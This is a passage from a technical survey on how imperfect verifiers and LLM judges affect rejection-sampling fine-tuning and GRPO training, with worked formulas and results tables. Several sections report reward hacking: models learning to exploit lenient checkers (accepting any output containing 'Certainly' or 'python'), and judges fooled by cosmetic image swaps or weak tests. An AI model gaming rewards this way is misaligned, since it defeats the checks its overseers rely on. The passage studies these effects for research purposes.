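|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 38% | 33% | 46% |
| 4 | 45% | 38% | 64% |
| 8 | 49% | 41% | 74% |

Allowing more attempts per question restores the original balance between easy and hard questions, but it raises the share of wrong answers from 29% to 41%. A hard question would take ten attempts on average with a perfect label but takes 2.8 with this judge, because the pipeline usually stops at a wrong answer that the judge has accepted.

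Problems that the model can't solve are the extreme case. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally difficult, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. They actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With ten attempts at each of those 44, the imaginary judge would accept at least one solution to about 97% of them, and nearly all the solutions it accepted would be wrong.

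Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the effect formally. They consider a question whose first accepted answer comes on attempt N. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and accepts each wrong one with the same probability ε. If we take the observed pass rate of 1 in N at face value, their equations imply that the accepted answer is wrong with probability

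(N − 1) · ε / (1 − ε)

up to a maximum of 100%. With an ε of 10%, this is 11% for two attempts, 33% for four and 78% for eight. A pass rate based on one success is a very rough estimate, so the exact figures mean little. But Rao and colleagues also prove that the risk rises with N when they average over all the success rates the model might have.

The assumption of no false rejects matters more. A verifier may keep rejecting correct answers because they use an unusual notation. A question can then take many attempts, and a late acceptance is less likely to be a false accept than the formula implies.

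### What human experts found

To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each maths problem. A rule-based verifier checked each final answer against a key. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution, because their training method needs one of each. Three people with maths PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two LLM judges checked 1,000 from each. The table gives the share that each found wrong.

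| Attempts needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The rule had already matched the final answers with the key, so "wrong" here doesn't mainly mean a wrong final answer. The LLM judges had instructions to fail any solution with a serious error or an unjustified jump in its reasoning, even if its final answer was correct. The paper gives no separate criterion for the experts, but they presumably applied a similar one. Most of the 49% therefore probably have right answers but unsound reasoning, and would count as correct under a label based only on the final answer.

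One of the paper's case studies shows how bad such a solution can be. The problem asks for the whole-number part of √2 and for 1 divided by the decimal part. Llama-3.1-8B calculates 1/0.414 as about 2.42, then writes strings of unrelated words, and ends with 2.414, which matches the answer key's √2 + 1.

The rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to chance, although the step from 28% to 35% could be. Both LLM judges also found roughly twice as many faults in the last group as in the first. But in the last group, each judge failed at most half as many solutions as the experts did, so using either as a second filter would probably leave much of the bad reasoning in the data.

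The 28% isn't the error rate for all accepted solutions, because the experiment leaves out the easiest problems, those on which both of the first two attempts passed.

In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answer keys with 0. Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution that matched the false key in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1% with 16. With unaltered keys, the extra attempts roughly tripled the number of training pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, so a team that limits attempts to keep its data clean ends up with much less data.

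### Spreading attempts across questions

For a team with a fixed budget, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose giving each question one attempt in turn, dropping those whose answers the judge accepts, and repeating. A question with a failed attempt is probably harder than an untried one, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on the untried one. They prove that, with a large pool of questions, this order solves more questions than finishing them one at a time. The result extends to imperfect verifiers whose two error rates add up to less than 1, that is, whose J is positive.

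Suppose a large pool of questions is half easy and half hard. The imaginary judge would accept about 57 of 100 first attempts, and 41 of those would be correct. If the pipeline instead retried each question until the judge accepted an answer, 100 attempts would produce about 49 accepted answers, of which only 29 would be correct. Trying every question once before retrying any has the drawback of leaving fewer hard questions in the data, at least until the budget allows several rounds.

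### Limits on resampling

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the base rate, to predict how much accuracy will improve from sampling until the judge accepts. The prediction is exact for a single question with unlimited attempts. For a mixture of questions, it requires calculating the precision for each question and then averaging.

In the easy and hard example, precision over all the accepted outputs is 71% and the base rate is 45%, so the gain appears to be 26 points. But if every question gets an accepted answer, half of the answers come from easy questions, at 92% precision, and half from hard ones, at 25%. Accuracy then levels off at 59%, a gain of only 14 points. Lu and colleagues define precision over a whole dataset, so their figures may overstate the benefit in the same way. They found that predicted and actual gains were closely related, which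 supports using verifier gain to rank judges, but a ranking can be right even if all the predicted gains are too high. Iyengar avoids the problem by applying the formula to each task separately.

The limit means that a weak model with an imperfect verifier may never match a strong one. Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model. They used the benchmark's own tests as the verifier and the longer suite to label each program as correct or incorrect. For several weaker models, programs that passed the benchmark's tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. A small group of tasks with poor tests caused most of the gap, so better tests for those tasks would help more than further sampling.

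Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. More attempts increase the chance of finding a correct program, but the tasks that need more attempts are also the most likely to produce false accepts. The best number of attempts depended on the penalty, but it was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. Whether the same applies to training data depends on how much a wrong example harms the model trained on it.

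These results are consistent with the finding that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, because strong models also make fewer mistakes. Iyengar confirmed that finding for code, where wrong programs pass the tests more often when a more capable model wrote them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the correct outputs from both a strong and a weak model, but accepts 50% of the strong model's wrong outputs and only 30% of the weak model's. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak model 30%, the accepted data is 88% correct for the strong model and 56% correct for the weak one.

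If a judge gives scores, a team can raise the acceptance threshold instead of sampling more answers at the old threshold. On hard questions, where 10% of attempts are correct, the imaginary judge needs 2.8 attempts per accepted answer, and 25% of the accepted answers are correct. With a stricter threshold that accepts 65% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, it needs 9.1 attempts per accepted answer, and 59% of the accepted answers are correct.

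Dorner and colleagues work out where this leads. As the threshold rises, precision approaches

s·θ / (s·θ + 1 − θ)

where θ is the base rate and s is the ratio of TPR to FPR at the strictest thresholds. If that ratio never rises above 13, the value for the 65% and 5% threshold, precision on the hard questions can't exceed 59%, and further strictness only wastes attempts. If the judge gives its very highest scores only to correct answers, precision can reach 100%. Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same limit but generally needs more attempts to reach a given accuracy.

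A small trial can't reveal the limit on accuracy, because accuracy with few attempts per accepted answer depends on how the judge handles the answers it scores lowest, while the limit depends on how it handles those it scores highest. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results are compatible with either no further improvement or eventual perfect accuracy. On a grade-school maths question, they also observed that different judges produced similar accuracy at first and then diverged.

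Consulting more judges doesn't reliably raise the limit either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote lowers precision if it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

This can happen in a large panel whose members each have the imaginary judge's error rates. For example, 80% of the members might accept each of a third of the wrong answers, and 5% might accept each of the rest, for an average of 30%. Nearly every member might accept the same 90% of correct answers. A majority vote would then accept 33% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, so acceptance would multiply the odds of correctness by 2.7, instead of 3 for a single member.

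### When the judge resembles the model it filters

Many pipelines, including the one for GLM-5.2's agent trajectories, use the same model to write outputs and to judge them. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verifier gain was smallest when a model judged its own solutions, somewhat larger when it judged solutions from other models in its family, and largest when it judged solutions from other families.

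False accepts explain much of the pattern. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within model families and across them. A judge's filter therefore tends to keep the mistakes the judge would have made itself.

After training for reasoning, models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families gained less from judging themselves and more from judging other families. They rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.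 A second check by the same model may find little that the first one missed.

Part of the difference may instead come from whose solutions each judge graded. When a strong model judges its own solutions, there is little room for improvement and the mistakes are hard to spot. When it judges other families, many of the solvers are weaker. A fairer test would have the model and an outside judge grade the same solutions.

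Gains also varied by task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They were smaller for factual questions, because a judge can't check a fact it hasn't learned, and a model that is wrong about a fact will usually accept the same error when judging its own answer.

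## What does a model learn from the accepted examples?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives every accepted output the same weight, so a false accept might shape a model as much as a correct answer does. To measure the effect, researchers can train copies of one model on sets that differ only in their filter. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, did this for computer games and for short programs. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who wrote *Variation in Verification*.)

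### A strict and a lenient check on the same games

GameCraft-Bench gives a model a one-paragraph description of a game, and the model has to write a complete project for Godot, a free game engine. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects, then had it write eight projects for each of the 111 descriptions, 888 in all. A lenient check, which only opened each project and quit, accepted 887 of them because Godot can exit normally even if it can't read some of the code. A strict check also required the project to launch without errors in reading code or loading files, and only 73 passed.

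If we take the strict check as the label, the lenient check accepted all 73 working projects and 814 of the 815 broken ones. Its J is about 0.001, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which projects worked.

Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates and kept at most two working projects per description, which left 67. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-14B on these and the 111 reference projects. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same 111 projects and 67 that had passed the lenient check, 54 of which were broken. The table shows how often the resulting models' projects launched cleanly on 25 tasks from four kinds of game absent from the training data.

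| Training data | Clean launches |
|---|---|
| Reference projects only | 8.8% |
| Plus 67 copies of reference projects | 5.6% |
| Plus 67 projects from the lenient check | 8.6% |
| Plus 8 projects from the strict check | 11.3% |
| Plus 67 projects from the strict check | 13.6% |
| Strict check, after three rounds | 42.2% |

In the second and third rounds, the latest model wrote new projects, and those that passed the strict check were added to the training set. Three repeats with different random seeds finished at an average of 43.7%, so the large improvement wasn't due to one lucky run.

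The lenient check removed the whole benefit of the first round. Its 67 projects included 13 working ones, yet the model trained on them did worse than the one trained on eight working projects and no broken ones. The 54 broken projects probably cancelled out what the model would have learned from the 13. The comparison with the eight-project model is only suggestive because there were just 25 test tasks, but the difference in results between the two sets of 67 is well beyond chance (p = 0.0012).

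When Zhou and colleagues took the same number of projects from a later, better model, again keeping only clean launches, the rate rose from 13.6% to 22.4%. Both sets had perfect precision under the strict check, so the later model's projects must have been better in some way the check didn't measure.

The strict check also doesn't test whether a game matches its description, and a separate judge that played no part in training assessed this. Over the three rounds, projects that both launched and matched their description nearly tripled, from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. But clean launches rose almost fivefold, so the share of launching games that matched their description fell from about 57% to 34%. The model improved more at launching cleanly, which the filter checked, than at matching descriptions. Some of the fall in that share may come from harder tasks, whose games had rarely launched before.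 The judge was also strict enough to fail 6 of the 25 reference projects.

### The price of a false accept

For the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used APPS, a collection of programming problems with hidden unit tests. They briefly trained Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions, and it then solved 20.4% of 470 new problems on the first attempt. Next, they built sets of 1,300 of the model's own programs, all covering the same problems, and replaced a chosen share of the correct programs with failing ones. They trained on each set 23 times with different seeds.

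| Share of programs that are correct | Gain on new problems, in points | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is nearly proportional to precision. If this held for the imaginary judge at a base rate of 30%, its 56% precision would give a gain of about 4.2 points. The strict judge described earlier, with 85% precision, would give about 6.3 points from a set of the same size.

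In a further test, Zhou and colleagues found that wrong programs did more harm than missing ones. They compared several versions of a set of 944 correct programs. Replacing 236 of them with wrong programs lowered the score by 2.17 points. Deleting the same 236 and training on the remaining 708 lowered it by only 0.91 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Replacing the 236 with copies of other correct programs caused no measurable drop. A team that can identify a suspect part of its data should therefore delete it, even if it has no replacement.

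The harm from training on incorrect programs also seems to depend on how wrong they are. In another comparison, 1,300 fully correct programs gave a gain of 5.15 points. Programs that each passed at least half of their tests, but not all, still gave a gain of 2.11 points. Programs only required to have valid syntax and fail at least one test gave no gain (−0.10 points), and they reduced the share of problems the model could solve within eight attempts from 41.5% to 38.3%.

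But the evidence on near misses is mixed. Zhou and colleagues also tried filters that accepted any program passing at least a quarter or at least half of its tests. Of the programs these filters accepted, 44% and 58% respectively were fully correct. Both filters produced gains within 0.10 points of the proportional rule's, which suggests that the near misses helped little, if at all.

This matters for LLM judges because their false accepts are unlikely to be a random sample of failures. A judge presumably catches the most obvious failures, so the ones it accepts may be closer to correct and less harmful. But they may also be more similar to each other, and a model can learn a repeated mistake more easily than mistakes that vary between examples.

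### Why false rejects seemed to cost nothing

Zhou and colleagues then compared the two kinds of error. They built sets of 944 programs from 48 attempts at each problem, always with the same number of programs for each problem. When a quarter of the programs were false accepts, the model scored 1.58 points lower than with a clean set (95% interval 0.95 to 2.23). When they hid three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filled the set from the rest, the score changed by only −0.03 points (−0.74 to +0.63).

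The filter's 75% false-reject rate did no harm here, though it normally would, because the training set kept the same number of examples and the same problems. The 48 attempts had produced enough correct programs to replace the rejected ones, and no problem was dropped, so the model didn't see fewer problems or easier ones. The filter only changed which correct programs represented each problem, and these seem to have been largely interchangeable.

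A pipeline with a limited number of attempts has no such protection. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each question, and the model is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. A perfect label would keep at least one correct answer for almost every easy question and for 57% of the hard ones. A filter that rejected three quarters of the correct answers at random would keep at least one for 83% of the easy questions but only 18% of the hard ones. The training data would then lack correct answers to most of the hard questions that a perfect label would have kept.

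A judge's false rejects may also follow a pattern. If a judge rejects every solution that uses an unusual method, generating more outputs won't add that method to the accepted examples. Zhou and colleagues hid the same share of correct programs for every problem, so their result doesn't cover this case.

More attempts per problem can compensate for false rejects, but not for false accepts. In sets of 900 programs, going from 8 to 32 attempts added 1.62 points when the filter accepted only fully correct programs, because the extra attempts brought in problems that the set had lacked. When the filter accepted only near misses, the same increase added 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 attempts scored 1.78 points higher than the near-miss filter with 32.

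### The same errors under GRPO

When the verdict is a reward, a rejected answer affects training directly, so the comparison changes. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 50 problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They compared an error-free verifier with one that wrongly accepted 25% of failing programs and one that wrongly rejected 25% of correct programs. Both faulty verifiers had a J of 0.75.

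The final true reward was 0.696 with the clean verifier, 0.629 with false accepts and 0.608 with false rejects. So false rejects clearly lowered the reward here, although they had done no harm in the imitation experiment.

This follows from GRPO's formula. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. With an accurate verifier, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If the verifier wrongly rejects two of the eight, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the six accepted programs get an advantage of +0.58 and the two rejected ones get −1.73. Training then pushes the model away from two correct programs, whereas imitation training would only have left them out of the data.

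With the clean verifier, in 48.8% of groups every program received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. False rejects cut that share to 14.1%, while false accepts cut it only to 36.7%, because false accepts can't change the rewards in a group where every program is correct. False rejects therefore produced more training signal than the clean verifier did, but much of the extra signal pushed the model in the wrong direction.

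It is less certain that false rejects are worse than false accepts under GRPO. The true rewards differ by 0.021, less than the typical variation between training runs (0.03 to 0.05). On new problems, the models trained with false rejects scored 1.90 points lower than those trained with false accepts, but the interval runs from 5.08 points lower to 0.96 higher.

### Filters that use an LLM judge

The filters in these experiments were rules, some with errors added on purpose, and none was an LLM judge. Zhou and colleagues avoided judges because they had seen how easily one could be misled. GameCraft-Bench's official judge, GPT-5.5, scored a game's art 1.8 times as high after an agent replaced the coloured rectangles with ready-made images and left the code unchanged. Randomly chosen images raised the score just as much. False accepts with a pattern like this might teach a model something quite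 different from what it would learn from a random mix of failing programs.

The most direct test would be to filter one pool of outputs twice, once with a judge and once with a trusted label, and train a model on each filtered set. The experiment with GLM-5.2's agent trajectories compared judge filtering only with no filtering. Two other studies tested judges as filters, but neither made this comparison.

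In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of judges used to filter data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model wrote new sentence pairs to fit a given answer, and the researchers kept those that a small classifier got wrong. Many of these pairs probably had the wrong intended answer, because the classifier may have been marked wrong for a correct response. One, two or three judges then checked each pair, and the researchers kept it only if every judge agreed with the intended answer. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on SNLI, a standard benchmark for the task, after training on the remaining pairs mixed with original data. Its accuracy before this training was 88.48%.

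| Judges that had to agree | Pairs kept, large judges | Accuracy | Pairs kept, small judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,147 | 91.02% | 17,982 | 89.74% |
| 2 | 9,312 | 91.49% | 11,436 | 90.21% |
| 3 | 6,438 | 92.13% | 7,905 | 90.96% |

Accuracy rose as the number of pairs fell, and large judges did better than small ones at every step. Both are what we would expect if precision matters more than quantity. But the classifier reached 91.55% to 91.68% in comparable runs without a judge, so filtering with a single large judge, or even with three small ones, seems to have been worse than not filtering. This may be because judges that make many mistakes on hard pairs remove useful examples along with bad ones.

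Differences of this size are hard to interpret because Kazoom and colleagues give no error bars for these runs. The judges probably did not filter the test questions too, since SNLI's test set has only about 10,000 pairs and the single judge kept 16,147. However, the paper describes measuring accuracy "on the remaining items", which could mean that they did.

In *ARCTIC-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a judge to filter training tasks instead of outputs. Each task had a bug report, a reference fix and a test suite. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix, which is the usual standard for such data. The judge, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, wrote plausible but wrong fixes for each task and ran the tests on them. If a wrong fix passed, the judge marked the task as too loosely tested.

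The judge rejected 5,351 tasks (30.0%) because their tests passed incorrect fixes. In a task from the image library Pillow, for example, the only test used for grading called a function for inverting an image but didn't check the result, so a "fix" that returned the image unchanged passed. The judge rejected another 3,143 tasks (17.6%) because their tests failed correct fixes that differed from the reference. It kept 7,500 tasks, after rewriting the bug reports of 1,233 of them to state what the tests required.

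Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B either on these 7,500 tasks or on 7,500 that the judge had mostly rejected. The model trained on the accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared. By step 250, it had also solved 35.3% of its training tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 23.8% for the other model.

The experiment probably overstates the value of the filter. Liu and colleagues call the second set an unfiltered control, but the judge had rejected all but 657 of its tasks. In a truly unfiltered sample, about 42% would have been acceptable. The result shows that the judge could separate better tasks from worse ones, but not how much a team would gain by using it. The rewritten bug reports may also account for part of the difference.

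The second experiment in *ARCTIC-SWE* is better controlled, because both models trained on the same 4,889 loosely tested tasks. One model's reward came from the original tests, and the other's came from stronger tests that a language model had written and checked against the reference fix. With the stronger tests, the model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200. With the original tests, it never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps, although it appeared to master more of its training tasks (40.9% against 29.0% by step 250). These false accepts came from real test suites, and removing them improved the model. But the experiment used reinforcement learning, and most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run for each condition.

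### When a strict filter removes too much

Filtering training examples for correctness doesn't guarantee that the model improves. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, had Qwen3-4B make five attempts at each of many competition programming problems and chose 4,989 problems on which it had both passed and failed. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets that each contained one attempt at every chosen problem. The table shows the results on 105 new problems.

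| Fine-tuning data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failed attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passed attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on any of the sets made the model worse on a single attempt, even the set that contained only passing programs. That set did the least harm and improved the result over ten attempts. Training on random attempts gave a lower single-attempt score than training on failed ones. This makes little sense if correctness is what matters, so with only 105 problems, some of these differences are probably noise. Zhou and colleagues started with a model that had only light training on its task and had more to gain. A model that already reasons well may learn little from copying its own answers, even when a perfect filter has chosen them.

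Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) report results in *SERA* that seem to suggest filtering hardly matters. They had a strong teacher model change some code, turned the change into a written request, and asked the teacher to carry it out without seeing the original change. They then measured what share of the lines in the first change also appeared in the second. Requiring more or less overlap had minimal effect on a smaller model trained on the teacher's work.

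But overlap is a poor measure of correctness, because two good programs can solve the same problem with different lines, so we can learn little from the result about how much harm false accepts do. Shen and colleagues also argue that a long record of a teacher's work can be valuable even if the final code is wrong, since it shows how to read a request and find the relevant files. This is plausible for agents that learn from a stronger model, but less so for a model that trains on its own short answers.

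Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, make a stronger case against strict filters. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic programs that had passed tests written by a language model, plus a fixed set of other data. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the average score by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

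Faulty tests can produce this pattern. Suppose each model-written test is wrong for 5% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and that a wrong test rejects every correct program. Requiring two tests would keep correct programs for 90% of the easy problems and 64% of the hard ones. Requiring four would keep them for 81% of the easy problems and 41% of the hard ones.

Losing hard problems from the training data can make the trained model worse. Gureja and colleagues fixed the size of the set and changed only the mix of problems. Models trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than models trained on the opposite proportions, even though programs had to pass only 60% of their tests. When the problems were the same, training on correct programs instead of incorrect ones raised scores by 3 points. In their setting, the mix of problems mattered more than the correctness of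 the programs. However, a language model rated the difficulty, and its ratings may also have captured other qualities of the problems.

Their remedy is to relax the filter, either by accepting programs that pass most of their tests or by asking an LLM judge to assess them. These changes recovered useful data and raised scores by 2 to 4 points. Using the judge comes close to replacing a rule with a judge, but the rule was a set of fallible tests written by a model, so the judge may have helped mainly by accepting correct programs that the tests had wrongly rejected. Lowering the pass mark helped only when the tests were thorough. With simple tests, it let through too many wrong programs and lowered scores.

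These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that false rejects were harmless only while every problem stayed in the set. A filter that raises precision by dropping hard problems may do more harm than good. To avoid this, a team can set a quota of accepted outputs for each question and generate more attempts for questions that fall short under a strict filter. But on questions that a model gets right only 10% of the time, 41% of accepted answers would be wrong even with the strict judge, so the hardest questions may need a better verifier, not just a stricter threshold.

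## What changes when the verdict is a reward?

With a filter, a false reject only leaves a correct output out of the training data, whereas under GRPO it makes the model less likely to produce that output. Training also makes any feature the judge favours more common, which changes the judge's error rates.

### What random errors do

If errors are random, they give the model no pattern to learn, and their effect follows from GRPO's formula. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked it out for a single question that the model answers wrongly with probability w. In a large group of answers, the average reward is the acceptance rate

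a = (1 − w)·TPR + w·FPR = TPR − w·J

Each reward is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is σ = √(a(1 − a)).

GRPO subtracts a from each reward and divides by σ. A correct answer earns TPR on average, so its average advantage is (TPR − a)/σ. A wrong answer earns FPR on average, so its average advantage is (FPR − a)/σ. The difference between them is

(TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

When 70% of answers are wrong, the imaginary judge has an a of 0.48 and a σ of 0.50. Correct answers get +0.84 on average and wrong ones get −0.36, a difference of 1.20. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be 2.18.

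The next step turns this difference into a change in w. Suppose a single adjustable score z sets w, through w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each answer moves z in proportion to its advantage, multiplied by how strongly z affects the log-probability of that answer. This effect is 1 − w for a wrong answer and −w for a correct one. Averaged over both kinds of answer, the push on z is −w(1 − w)·J/σ. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much, so

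rate of change of w = −η · [w(1 − w)]² · J/σ

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive as long as the model sometimes gets the question right and sometimes wrong. The sign of J therefore decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer. If it is 0, their share only drifts at random. If it is below 0, they take over.

The formula also implies that learning is slow on questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, and that it never starts on questions the model cannot solve.

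Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change the speed of learning but not where it ends. The slowdown depends on the share of wrong answers. By the formula, learning is 55% as fast with the imaginary judge as with a perfect verifier when 70% of answers are wrong, but only 39% as fast when 5% are wrong. The end point does change if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it often does. The share of wrong answers then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

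To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight programs per problem, and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
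| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts, with a collapse at a J of only −0.1. But no model trained with errors had caught up with the clean run when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would eventually match it.

### Why false accepts cost more in this experiment

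At the same J of 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects (14.6% against 16.0%). Rad and colleagues link this to their prediction that, late in training, the share of wrong answers will shrink in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier makes no false rejects, but only 1/t if it does. However, that prediction favours the verifier with false accepts, which did worse.

The general formula explains the result better. About 87% of programs were wrong at the start, and with that share J/σ is 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false rejects and 0.68 for the one that makes only false accepts. The first verifier accepts so few programs that each acceptance gets a large advantage. These values assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the average differences are about 0.75 and 0.60, so the difference is still larger for the verifier that makes only false rejects.

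False accepts do more harm than false rejects on questions the model gets wrong more than half the time, and the order reverses on questions it mostly gets right. This fits the GRPO experiment by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, in which false rejects seemed slightly worse on problems of medium difficulty. J alone is therefore not enough for choosing a judge, even when errors are random, and the better choice may change during training.

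### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. With accurate rewards, the model's score rose from 0.487 to 0.890. When the researchers inverted the test results for a random 5% to 20% of groups, the final score stayed within one point of 0.890. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%.

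Inverting 20% of the results gives a J of 0.6, the same as the hypothetical judge's, so a loss of less than a point is encouraging. But the 95% interval for that loss is wide, running from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

This kind of noise is also unusually mild. It inverts the results of every program in a group, which reverses the sign of each advantage but doesn't change its size. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times what it would be without noise. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model returned to a task, so the errors tended to cancel out.

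Flipping the results of single programs did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training, though the 0.864 is based on only two runs. Under GRPO's formula, inverting a whole group of eight correct programs leaves the rewards equal and changes nothing, but wrongly rejecting one gives that program an advantage of −2.65, which may explain the difference.

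Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different kind of label error and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys earlier researchers had replaced with the model's own wrong answers. Those researchers had reported only small losses from training on this data. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form.

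Removing those problems left 12,769 with keys that really were wrong. Training on these alone gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct keys, and no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Fewer wrong keys did less harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

The model earned 149% more reward on average with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Training on the wrong keys then made it more confident in its mistakes. It also reduced the number of problems the model could solve when given several attempts at each.

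Gupta and Joshi argue that the two results are compatible because the errors differ. A random flip misleads the model once, and the next verdict on the same question is probably right. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. On that question the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so its J is negative, even if its average J over all questions is high.

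The results are also closer than the two papers' titles suggest. The other study's loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is close to what Plesner and colleagues found, and its largest losses come from data with no correct keys. But real datasets can be very noisy. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

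The damage from wrong rewards depends on the model as well as the type of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which purely random reward flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study fixed the amount of training, included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about six points. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of questions well, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

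Some of the apparent tolerance of errors may be a property of Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, a model should learn nothing from random rewards. Training may have amplified a style of reasoning the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Llama models gained little or got worse.

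### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key affects only one question, but if a judge is lenient towards a certain phrase or format, the model can exploit that on every question. Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to their arithmetic checker. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after 500 training steps. Its accuracy before training was about 21%.

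| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common layout | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% |

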